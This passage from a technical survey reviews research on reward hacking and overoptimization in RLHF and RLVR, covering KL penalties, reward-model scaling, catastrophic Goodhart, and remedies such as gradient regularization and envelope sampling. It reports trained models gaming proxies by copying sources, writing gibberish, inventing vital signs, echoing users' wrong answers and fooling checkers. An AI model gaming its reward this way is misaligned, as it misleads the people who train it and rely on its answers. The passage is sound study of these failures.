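Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four summaries. Their instructions favored summaries that made sense on their own and stated the important points accurately, and treated any information that wasn't in the source as a fault. Sentiment had needed only 5,000 choices, but here the researchers collected up to 60,000 for each kind of text. The table shows how often labellers preferred the policy trained on 60,000 choices to each alternative:

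| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

A 96% win rate over human-written summaries is suspicious for a 2019 language model, and the last row suggests an explanation. The policy had mostly learned to copy, repeating whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summaries. They also preferred those sentences to the human-written summaries 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% of the time on news articles.

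The copying was at least selective. On Reddit, the policy began its summary with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "so". Untuned GPT-2 skipped these openings too, so this isn't good evidence that the reward model could recognize important sentences.

One explanation that Ziegler and colleagues give is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The labellers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. Untuned GPT-2 copied some of the time, its copied summaries were accurate, and training reinforced them. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves and counted how many made only claims that the source supported:

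| Training | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned GPT-2) | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries, then labellers' choices | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Labellers' choices only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The policy in the third row copied whole sentences far less often (6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news), but when it paraphrased, it often made sentences false by swapping names or running several sentences together. For a reader who mainly wants to avoid false statements, the copying policy was the best of the four.

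But labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, which accuracy doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers were checking for copying, since it is quick to see whether a sentence appears in the source. If so, the labellers' choices were a proxy for quality, and a reward model that predicted them perfectly could still have rewarded the wrong thing.

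The agreement rates fit this explanation. On sentiment, labellers agreed with the researchers slightly more often than with one another. On Reddit summaries, they agreed with one another 46% of the time and with the researchers only 38% of the time, as one would expect if they shared a shortcut that the researchers didn't use. This is weak evidence, since the margins of error are about five points.

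The KL penalty was in place throughout but could have done little to prevent copying. Once a summary has repeated the first few words of a source sentence, a language model usually gives the rest of that sentence a high probability, so copying it requires little drift from the original model.

### Fresh labels

Collecting labels during training made no difference for sentiment, but it did for summaries. Labellers preferred the policy trained with these fresh labels to one trained only on judgments of the original model's summaries 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but the results table gives 64%.) The policy trained without fresh labels often wrote inaccurate summaries of Reddit posts.

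This is probably because training the policy to summarize changed its output more. A reward model trained on the original GPT-2's summaries had relatively few copied sentences in its training data, while the policy it later scored produced almost nothing but copied sentences.

But live collection also made the copying harder to detect. Scale AI had to assess its workers while their answers were going into training, so the reward model might have learned from a poor labeller's choices before Scale identified that person. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labels should come in large batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains.

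In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues carried out this plan at OpenAI, using Reddit posts and larger models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on all the labels so far. They also worked much more closely with the labellers. New labellers completed paid training, and the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Before seeing the post or comparing its two summaries, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

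Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons between two summaries, where chance agreement is 50%. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the labellers were now applying roughly the same standard as the researchers.

After an adjustment for length, labellers preferred the largest policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. This is lower than the 96% in 2019 but much more believable, because the policy no longer won by copying. About 46% of the word pairs in its summaries appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for a model of the same size trained only on human-written summaries and 61% for one not trained on summaries.

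The training objective was still a reward model's score minus a KL penalty, although the reference model was now trained on human-written summaries. The improvement therefore came mostly from better labels, larger models and a better starting point.

### Too much optimization, as judged by people

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise against a reward model before it stopped being useful. They trained several policies against an earlier reward model, varying only the penalty coefficient β, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A β of 0.10 gave a KL divergence of 3.8 nats, 0.07 gave 9.4 and 0.05 gave 19.0. Halving β multiplied the divergence by five, close to the factor of four that the bell-curve calculation predicts for an optimal policy.

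A little optimization against the reward model produced summaries that labellers liked more. As the policies drifted further, labellers began to like the summaries less, while the reward model still predicted improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

The paper includes samples from a policy whose KL divergence from the reference model had reached 250 nats. Summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so each token was on average at least 180 times as likely under this policy as under the reference model. One summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Another begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". Most then mention something "negatively effecting" the writer's life and end with an angry plea for change and "pls halp".

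These summaries show both reward hacking and distribution collapse, as in the sentiment run without a penalty, but they still give the rough gist of each post. The reward model had learned to compare a summary with its source, and it could still do so after the policy had stopped writing ordinary English.

Another of the paper's tests suggests where the pleas for help came from. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries of posts from a section of Reddit where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the one behind the bad samples, scored the version with the unneeded question higher about 66% of the time. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset concern relationships, so a request for help often belongs in the summary. The reward model had probably learned this pattern,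 and the policy then applied it everywhere. The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the original summaries higher about 75% of the time.

When Stiennon and colleagues sampled many summaries and kept the one with the best score on ROUGE, the word-overlap measure from earlier summarization research, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model. The learned reward was a better proxy than ROUGE, though both eventually led to worse summaries.

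The probability of a summary under the reference model was also a poor guide to quality. Labellers preferred the more probable of two summaries about 54 to 62% of the time, depending on the models, when both came from models trained only on human-written examples. This fell to 47 or 48%, no better than chance, when both came from the policy trained on human feedback. The KL penalty partly rewards probable text, which helps to exclude gibberish but evidently doesn't help identify the better of two decent summaries from a good policy.

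### Two assistants in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to almost any request a user might type. It introduced InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. GPT-3 first learned to imitate the example answers. The researchers then fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the policy against it with PPO. To limit overoptimization of the reward model, they added a KL penalty at each token for drifting from the model trained on the examples.

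Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This preliminary check partly addresses a concern about the 2019 experiments, in which the same pool of people supplied the training data and judged the policies.

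The KL penalty didn't preserve all of GPT-3's abilities. Reinforcement learning made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and at translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training on predicting ordinary text, without making labellers like the answers less.

The penalty probably missed these losses because it measures the policy's divergence from the reference model only on the policy's own answers to the training prompts. If few of those prompts involve translation from French, the policy can get much worse at it without adding much to the measured divergence.

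A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described similar work at Anthropic, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers used the KL divergence to measure how far training had gone, and so found its square-root relation with reward.

They also devised a test for overoptimization that needs no extra human ratings. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. The policy trained against one model while the other only scored its answers. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit that model's own flaws. Larger reward models were more robust.

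This test can detect errors that come from one reward model's particular data, but not errors that both models share. If labellers in both halves had favored copied sentences, for example, the two scores would have kept rising together.

Bai and colleagues also found that fresh labels helped. About once a week, they updated their models, had crowdworkers compare responses from the new versions, and added those comparisons to the data. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants considerably higher. The researchers got the same result in a controlled experiment that kept the amount of data fixed, so the benefit didn't come just from having more labels. Fresh labels had also helped more with the 2019 summaries than with the sentiment task.

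### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people because human judgments are too expensive to trace the full rise and fall in quality under many conditions. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those labels.

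They fitted formulas to the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With a and b as fitted constants, the gold score is

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Zero is the initial policy's average score. The constant a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how strongly later drift reduces it.

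Calculus shows that the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = a / (2b), and the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at ln d = a/b − 1, and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. If a is 1 and b is 0.40, for example, reinforcement learning reaches its best gold score, about 1.8, at 20 nats and returns to its starting score at about 150 nats.

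Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably doesn't hold close to zero, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

#### Noise and unfamiliar text

The two constants may correspond to different kinds of error. Suppose that a proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise, and that the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. When a policy finds answers with higher proxy scores, half of the gain comes from noise, so the gold score rises only half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls.

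Noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that length is good without limit, and a policy will eventually write answers that are much too long. They interpret *a* as mainly reflecting the noise and *b* as mainly reflecting these failures on unfamiliar text.

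Under reinforcement learning, larger proxy models had a smaller b but almost the same a. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more optimization before the gold score peaks. In the example above, lowering b from 0.40 to 0.35 would move the peak from about 20 nats to about 41 and raise the best gold score from 1.8 to 2.2.

More data helped too, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Making the policy larger made little difference to overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

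#### What the KL penalty added

Gao and colleagues ran nearly all of their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty. When they did vary the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted. For example, a policy held at 20 nats by a penalty scored no better than an unpenalized policy measured at 20 nats. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

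This is consistent with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which guarantees only the highest *proxy* reward for a given amount of drift. Some of the increase in that reward can come from the proxy's mistakes.

In this experiment the penalty worked like stopping training early. It is still useful because early stopping requires knowing when to stop, and outside an experiment there is no gold score to show when that is. A penalty limits the drift without monitoring, although a researcher still has to choose β. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings. PPO's own limit on each update slowed the drift in all the runs, and the researchers didn't know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

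Their formula also suggests why fresh labels help. If researchers split training into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each one, and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. In the example with b at 0.40, using four rounds to reach 20 nats would add about 2.5 points, more than doubling the gain. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and real rounds are unlikely to be so independent. The calculation also implies that fresh labels reduce errors on unfamiliar text but not ordinary noise.

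### How much drift a set of labels can support

Overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these judgments, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. This suggests that the late decline Rafailov and colleagues had noticed in their DPO dialogue results may well have been overoptimization. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

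In 2026, Aouad and colleagues worked out how the safe amount of drift depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the true values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K nats can then gain at most σ√(2K), the same expression as in the bell-curve calculation for the KL penalty.

The number of labels separately limits how much a policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they provide no information about any others. The best of 2M random draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 ln 2M) above average, so no policy can gain more than that from the labels, however far it drifts. (The full result also allows for the fact that only some of the labelled answers are relevant to any one prompt.) The amount of useful drift therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of labels,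 and drifting further mostly gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors.

Because logarithms grow slowly, going from 5,000 comparisons to 60,000 raises this limit only from 4.3σ to 4.8σ. This may help explain why 20,000 sentiment labels gave no clear improvement over 5,000 in 2019, since the predicted difference of about 7% would have been hard to detect.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could produce grew roughly with the square root of ln M. The fit was only a little looser when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. A curve based on ln M itself fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse for every proxy.

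These results come from choosing among or reweighting 8,192 existing answers per prompt, without using human labels or training the policy. The square-root law is therefore better established for selecting answers than for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually moves the policy further from its starting point for the same gain, so using the formula directly to set a KL target for PPO would be a mistake.

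### A fixed classifier and a learned preference model

The 2019 sentiment classifier never changed, so a string it wrongly scored as positive would always get that score. But researchers can update a learned preference model with judgments of the policy's newest outputs. By their last round, Stiennon and colleagues had collected more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained against the previous reward model. If such a policy had exploited a flaw, labellers could mark the result as bad, and the next reward model could learn from it.

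The preference model also has a harder task than a sentiment classifier, which gives a cheerful sentence a high score whether or not it fits the story. A reward model for summaries has to detect mistakes about who did what to whom. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their largest reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

The reward model was less reliable when the better summary was also shorter. Labellers edited some summaries to improve them, and when an edit shortened the summary, the model preferred the new version less than two thirds of the time, compared with about 76% for people. Length is easy to measure and usually indicates that a summary covers more of the post, much as the word "love" usually indicates a satisfied customer.

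An assistant's answers are judged on qualities that can conflict, a difficulty that did not arise when rewards measured only how positive or negative a text's tone was. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. This is understandable, since a detailed answer to a request for help with a bank robbery is helpful in one sense and harmful in another. Training on both kinds of comparison largely solved the problem, especially for larger models.

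Finally, the people who supply the labels can be fooled. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves this out, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Real labellers introduce a second gap, between what people choose and what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The copied summaries are a milder case, in which the labellers' shortcut may have been at fault rather than an error in the reward model.

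A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would only reproduce such a labelling mistake more faithfully, and a KL penalty can't correct it if the deceptive answers are fluent and ordinary. Better labelling can correct it, as the 2020 summaries showed, but only if someone notices the problem. The OpenAI researchers could notice it by reading a short summary next to its source. A long technical answer is much harder to check, and a labeller who can't check it may choose whichever answer sounds more confident or agreeable.

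## Where the KL penalty falls short and what is used instead

The KL penalty penalizes the policy for text that is improbable under the reference model, whether or not the text is wrong. If the reference model sometimes makes a certain mistake, the policy can make it far more often and incur only a small penalty.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments. A second language model scored how complete each note was. Complete notes usually list vital signs such as blood pressure, so this judge also gave high scores to notes with invented vital signs. Before training, 1.6% of the notes contained at least three invented vital signs. In one version of the experiment this rose to 19.8%, even though the researchers used DPO, which builds in the same restraint as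 a KL penalty. If nothing else about the notes changed, the increase would add only about 0.33 nats of KL divergence. A policy that invented vital signs in every note could stay near 4 nats, well below OpenAI's 10-nat target for its sentiment runs. Text that the original model would rarely write adds a lot of KL divergence even when it is accurate.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for rewards from a program that accepts or rejects answers. Suppose the program accepts both answer A and answer B, and one of them is wrong. Training should make the wrong answer rarer without making the correct one rarer. But the rewards, the probabilities and the KL penalty are the same whether A or B is wrong, so any method that relies on them alone makes the same update in both cases and fails in at least one. A KL penalty can still help on particular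 tasks, for instance when the wrong answers are rare under the reference model, but it can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers.

### Rare but enormous errors

The penalty can also fail in a more extreme way. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that under some conditions a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence approaches zero.

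They treat the proxy reward as the sum of a text's true value and an error. The important property is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If this happens more slowly than any exponential decline, the error distribution has a heavy tail. Financial returns are a familiar example, since a few extreme days can outweigh years of ordinary ones.

With a heavy tail, a policy can leave nearly all of its output alone and very occasionally write a text with a gigantic score. Kwa and colleagues pick a threshold *t* and raise the share of texts that score above it to *c/t*, for some constant *c*. These texts then contribute at least *c* points to the average reward. For an invented example, let *c* be 10, and suppose that one in *t*³ of the reference model's texts scores above *t*. The last column gives the cost of the same change if the tail were exponential:

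| Threshold | Share above it, reference model | Share above it, policy | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence with an exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

In every row, the high-scoring texts contribute at least 10 points to the average reward. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence required for this falls as the threshold rises, because the policy can produce such texts less often and their probability under the reference model doesn't fall fast enough to offset that. With an exponential tail the divergence stays near 10 nats, and with a bell curve it would rise with the threshold.

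The policy in the bottom row behaves like the reference model 999 times out of 1,000, so its true value is almost the same. Kwa and colleagues show that whenever the true value itself has a light tail, a very small KL divergence allows only a very small gain in true value, while the proxy reward can grow without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

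The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might never find one. Kwa and colleagues conjecture that steering toward a fixed KL target, as OpenAI did, would probably still end badly if errors had heavy tails. They expect that, with the divergence held constant, the policy could raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and would gain little from improving its ordinary text.

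They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, and mostly found that they don't. They collected 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model and scored them with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, and so did a smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

Random samples reveal little about the most extreme scores, so the researchers also ran a search program that changed tokens to raise the score. The best string it found was so improbable that using it for 1% of replies would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. At a β of 0.1, such a string would need to score about 134 points above average to be worth using. Gibberish can therefore score far above good answers, as Zhang and colleagues found, without coming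 close to meeting the theorem's condition. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

If errors have light tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors and true value are related, so the texts a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad. Even if errors average zero at every level of quality, they may be large only for mediocre texts, and the highest scores can then go to mediocre texts that the model happened to overrate.

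A reward with an upper limit rules out the catastrophic case, which is another reason to use the log probability of "positive" as the sentiment reward instead of the log odds. But a limit can distort a reward that ought to vary widely. For example, a stock-trading agent with a bounded reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### A steeper penalty

Using a different measure of drift can increase the penalty on rare texts. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π / ρ, while the chi-squared (χ²) divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. A text that has become 22,000 times as likely counts as 10 in the KL average and 22,000 in the χ² average.

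In the heavy-tail example, the χ² divergence is about 10,000 at a threshold of 100 and about 1,000,000 at a threshold of 10,000. Rarer exploits therefore incur a larger χ² penalty, whereas the KL penalty for them is smaller.

*Correlated Proxies* also derives a guarantee from this measure. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference model's own output, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

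gain in true reward ≥ (1 / r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² divergence of 1, the true reward is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.5. But the guarantee covers only small drift. A KL divergence of 10 nats implies a χ² divergence of at least 22,000, and the proxy reward would then have to rise by 89 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

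In a chatbot experiment that used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, the untrained model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The χ² runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.27 for KL. But the 0.13 difference between the two scores is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation, so it is weak evidence that χ² does better on average.

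The paper's larger gains came from having the penalty compare the situations policies reach instead of the actions they take. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin each time, stay close to the reference policy's doses, and still let patients' blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on the doses didn't improve on the reference policy. Penalizing drift in the situations the policy reached, including blood sugar levels, cut the loss by about a third. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot writing a single reply, but they may differ for agents that take many steps and use tools.

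### Resetting the reference model

Another option is to keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the frozen reference model with a copy of the current policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested these resets on summaries of Reddit posts in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They used a large reward model to measure how often the policy's summary beat the dataset's. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, resets raised this win rate from 62% to 78%. Two of the other three policies also improved substantially, but the strongest stayed at about 82%.

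This is surprising because, in theory, a reset only weakens the penalty. If every round of training reached its best policy, *i* rounds with a coefficient of β would end where a single round with β / *i* would. Three rounds at 0.3 would be the same as one round at 0.1. In the invented example used earlier to explain the penalty, lowering the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the model's output from text about weddings to gibberish.

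Yet when Ackermann and colleagues lowered β instead of using resets, no value worked as well. They concluded that resets help by changing how training proceeds, and they attributed the benefit to the shape of the reward.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

A proxy reward has a sharp peak where a tiny change to a text changes its score a lot. Real quality rarely changes so abruptly, so a sharp peak is probably an error in the proxy. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks only when it has a certain format.

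The gradient measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's parameters change. In the runs with resets, the reward leveled off before the gradient shrank. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the text the policy was writing at that point. Each reset therefore started from a point where the reward was more trustworthy.

Gradient regularization aims for this directly. It drops the KL penalty and subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the reward, which steers training away from parameters where the gradient is large. To estimate the effect of this term, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. In one set of runs, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the more than 7 seconds spent generating the answers.

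Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on general instructions, tuning the strength of each one separately. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer:

| Restraint | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
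| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets did no better than an ordinary KL penalty here, so their advantage on summaries doesn't seem to generalize. Gradient regularization performed best at every model size, but the models were small and no people rated the answers.

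Gradient regularization also has a weakness, because it may favor a broad, flat region even when the reward there is wrong. OpenAI's wedding stories might be an example, since a sentiment reward presumably scores almost any wedding scene highly, whatever the details. Ackermann and colleagues mention the general risk but didn't observe it in their experiments.

### Comparing several reward models

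An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same text. The score is more likely to be right if the models agree, while disagreement may mean that the text is unlike anything in their training data.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, used this idea with text-to-image models. One reward measured whether software could read the requested words in the image. Ordinary training on it gave noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds. To catch such cases, the researchers ranked every image in a batch by this reward and by two other reward models that the policy was not trained on. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.95 minus their average of 0.35, or 0.60.

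He et al. applied the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images. They found that penalizing about 10% of each batch was enough to prevent reward hacking, which left the policy free to improve on the rest. They also reset the reference model periodically and gave extra credit to good images that differed from the others.

Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, this penalty depends partly on whether the reward is believable. But an ensemble, like Anthropic's pair of reward models, can't detect a mistake that all its members share. It also isn't clear that a share of 10% would be enough for text, where a readable but false answer may get a high score from every reward model.

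### Choosing which outputs to label

All of these methods are meant to work despite a flawed reward. A more direct remedy is to correct the reward with new labels, but these have to cover the outputs where the reward is wrong. Labels for the original model's typical outputs often don't. In the clinical-notes experiment, notes with many invented vital signs were so rare at first that a small sample would probably contain none.

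Dandapanthula and colleagues propose *envelope sampling*, which uses a first, disposable round of training to find out where the judge goes wrong:

1. Train a model against the uncorrected judge.
2. Sample its outputs, keeping a larger share of the ones it rarely writes.
3. Have experts label this sample.
4. Use the labels to correct the judge.
5. Go back to the original model and train it against the corrected judge.

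The second step gives extra weight to rare outputs because once the corrected judge stops rewarding one exploit, the final model may adopt another that the first model seldom used. The researchers prove an upper limit on how much is lost by training on the corrected judge instead of the true reward. The limit grows with the corrected judge's remaining error on the labelled sample. It also grows if the sample underrepresents outputs that could become common after training, including those of models partway between the corrected judge's best policy and the ideal one. Envelope sampling minimizes the worst-case underrepresentation, provided that the original judge, the corrected judge and the true reward aren't too far apart, which usually can't be checked in advance.

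For the clinical notes, a language model rewrote the judge's scoring instructions in response to just eight labelled examples. When those examples came from the original model, training led to the 19.8% of notes with three or more invented vital signs, and overall quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they came from envelope sampling, the share of such notes was 1.0% and quality rose slightly to 0.658. Envelope sampling therefore prevented the damage but barely improved on the original model's notes, at least according to GPT-5.6 Terra, which stood in for physicians and provided both the labels and the quality scores.

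A second experiment isolated the effect of the sampling. A language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimizing against this judge raised the rate of wrong answers from 3.1% to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on answers sampled from the original model, but only 2.1% with 256 labels on answers from envelope sampling. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 from the original model. The experiment was simpler than ordinary training because the model could choose between only two answers to each question, which let the researchers calculate the best policy exactly.

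Moya and colleagues also use extra labels, but collect them during the main training run. People or a more reliable checker audit some of the accepted answers. The program calculates which update would make the audited errors more common, then moves the policy in the opposite direction, leaving out any part of that change that would slow the growth in reward. An error that had a one-in-ten chance of being audited counts ten times, to make up for similar errors that nobody audited. In a language-model experiment where correctness had been falling as reward rose, this correction reversed the fall. It can't correct errors that auditors have no chance of seeing or that they also make themselves.

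### Training without the penalty

Many developers now train models on mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2025 training reports for GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples of dropping the KL penalty for such tasks, and the Kimi team's report as an example of keeping it for stability.

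There are two main reasons to drop the KL penalty when a program checks the answers. If the program can tell right answers from wrong ones, the policy has much less to exploit. The training is also often meant to get the model to do something it could rarely do before, which the penalty discourages.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct answer earns 1 point. With a β of 0.2, the best policy under the penalty solves the problem only 13% of the time. With a β of 0.1 it solves it 96% of the time, and with no penalty it always solves it. The reward is entirely accurate in this example, so the penalty only lowers the success rate.

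Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, observed this in a small GPT-2 model that adds numbers by writing out each step. They first trained it on numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. The model tended to treat the longer numbers as if they were shorter, and most of its failures came from errors at a few tokens where it had to handle the extra digit. With the standard KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens rose but kept falling back to its starting level.

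Vassoyan and colleagues kept the penalty, despite their paper's title, but varied its weight from token to token. It was strong where the reference model was confident and weak where the reference model was uncertain, as it was at the extra digits. The model then learned the longer additions much better. The method doesn't help when the reference model is confidently wrong, because the penalty is still strong there. It has also been tested only in this one small experiment, on an 85-million-parameter model and a single kind of sum.

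Training a model without any restraint is riskier when the check is imperfect. Code can pass every available test and still fail on other inputs. Moya and colleagues describe earlier research in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After training, the models often just listed each example's label, and the checking program accepted this because it checked only the labels.

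Such errors can also compound, because as they become more common among accepted answers, they make up more of what training reinforces. Moya and colleagues simulated a policy whose answers initially passed the check two-thirds of the time, with 30% of the accepted answers wrong. At first, training raised both the acceptance rate and the share of correct answers. Later, the acceptance rate kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

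Ackermann and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the right amount of restraint depends on the reward. They trained models on grade-school mathematics problems twice, once with a rule that compared the final answer with the known one, and once with a language model that read the solution and gave it a score from 1 to 5. The judge also had the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on new problems:

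| Restraint | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the rule supplied the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger one's. When the judge supplied it, training the larger model without restraint nearly destroyed its ability to solve the problems, and the KL penalty prevented this. Unrestrained policies added needless brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge rewarded even though it had been given the correct answer.

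Gradient regularization helped even with the rule-based reward. Part of that reward was for formatting, which is easier to learn than mathematics, and without regularization the smaller model focused too much on formatting. On the hardest fifth of a more difficult problem set, an unrestrained model's accuracy peaked early at 15.2% and then fell to 14.3%, while the regularized model reached 16.2%. Some restraint can therefore be useful even when the check is accurate, although the KL penalty may be the wrong kind.

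### Models that aim for the grader's approval

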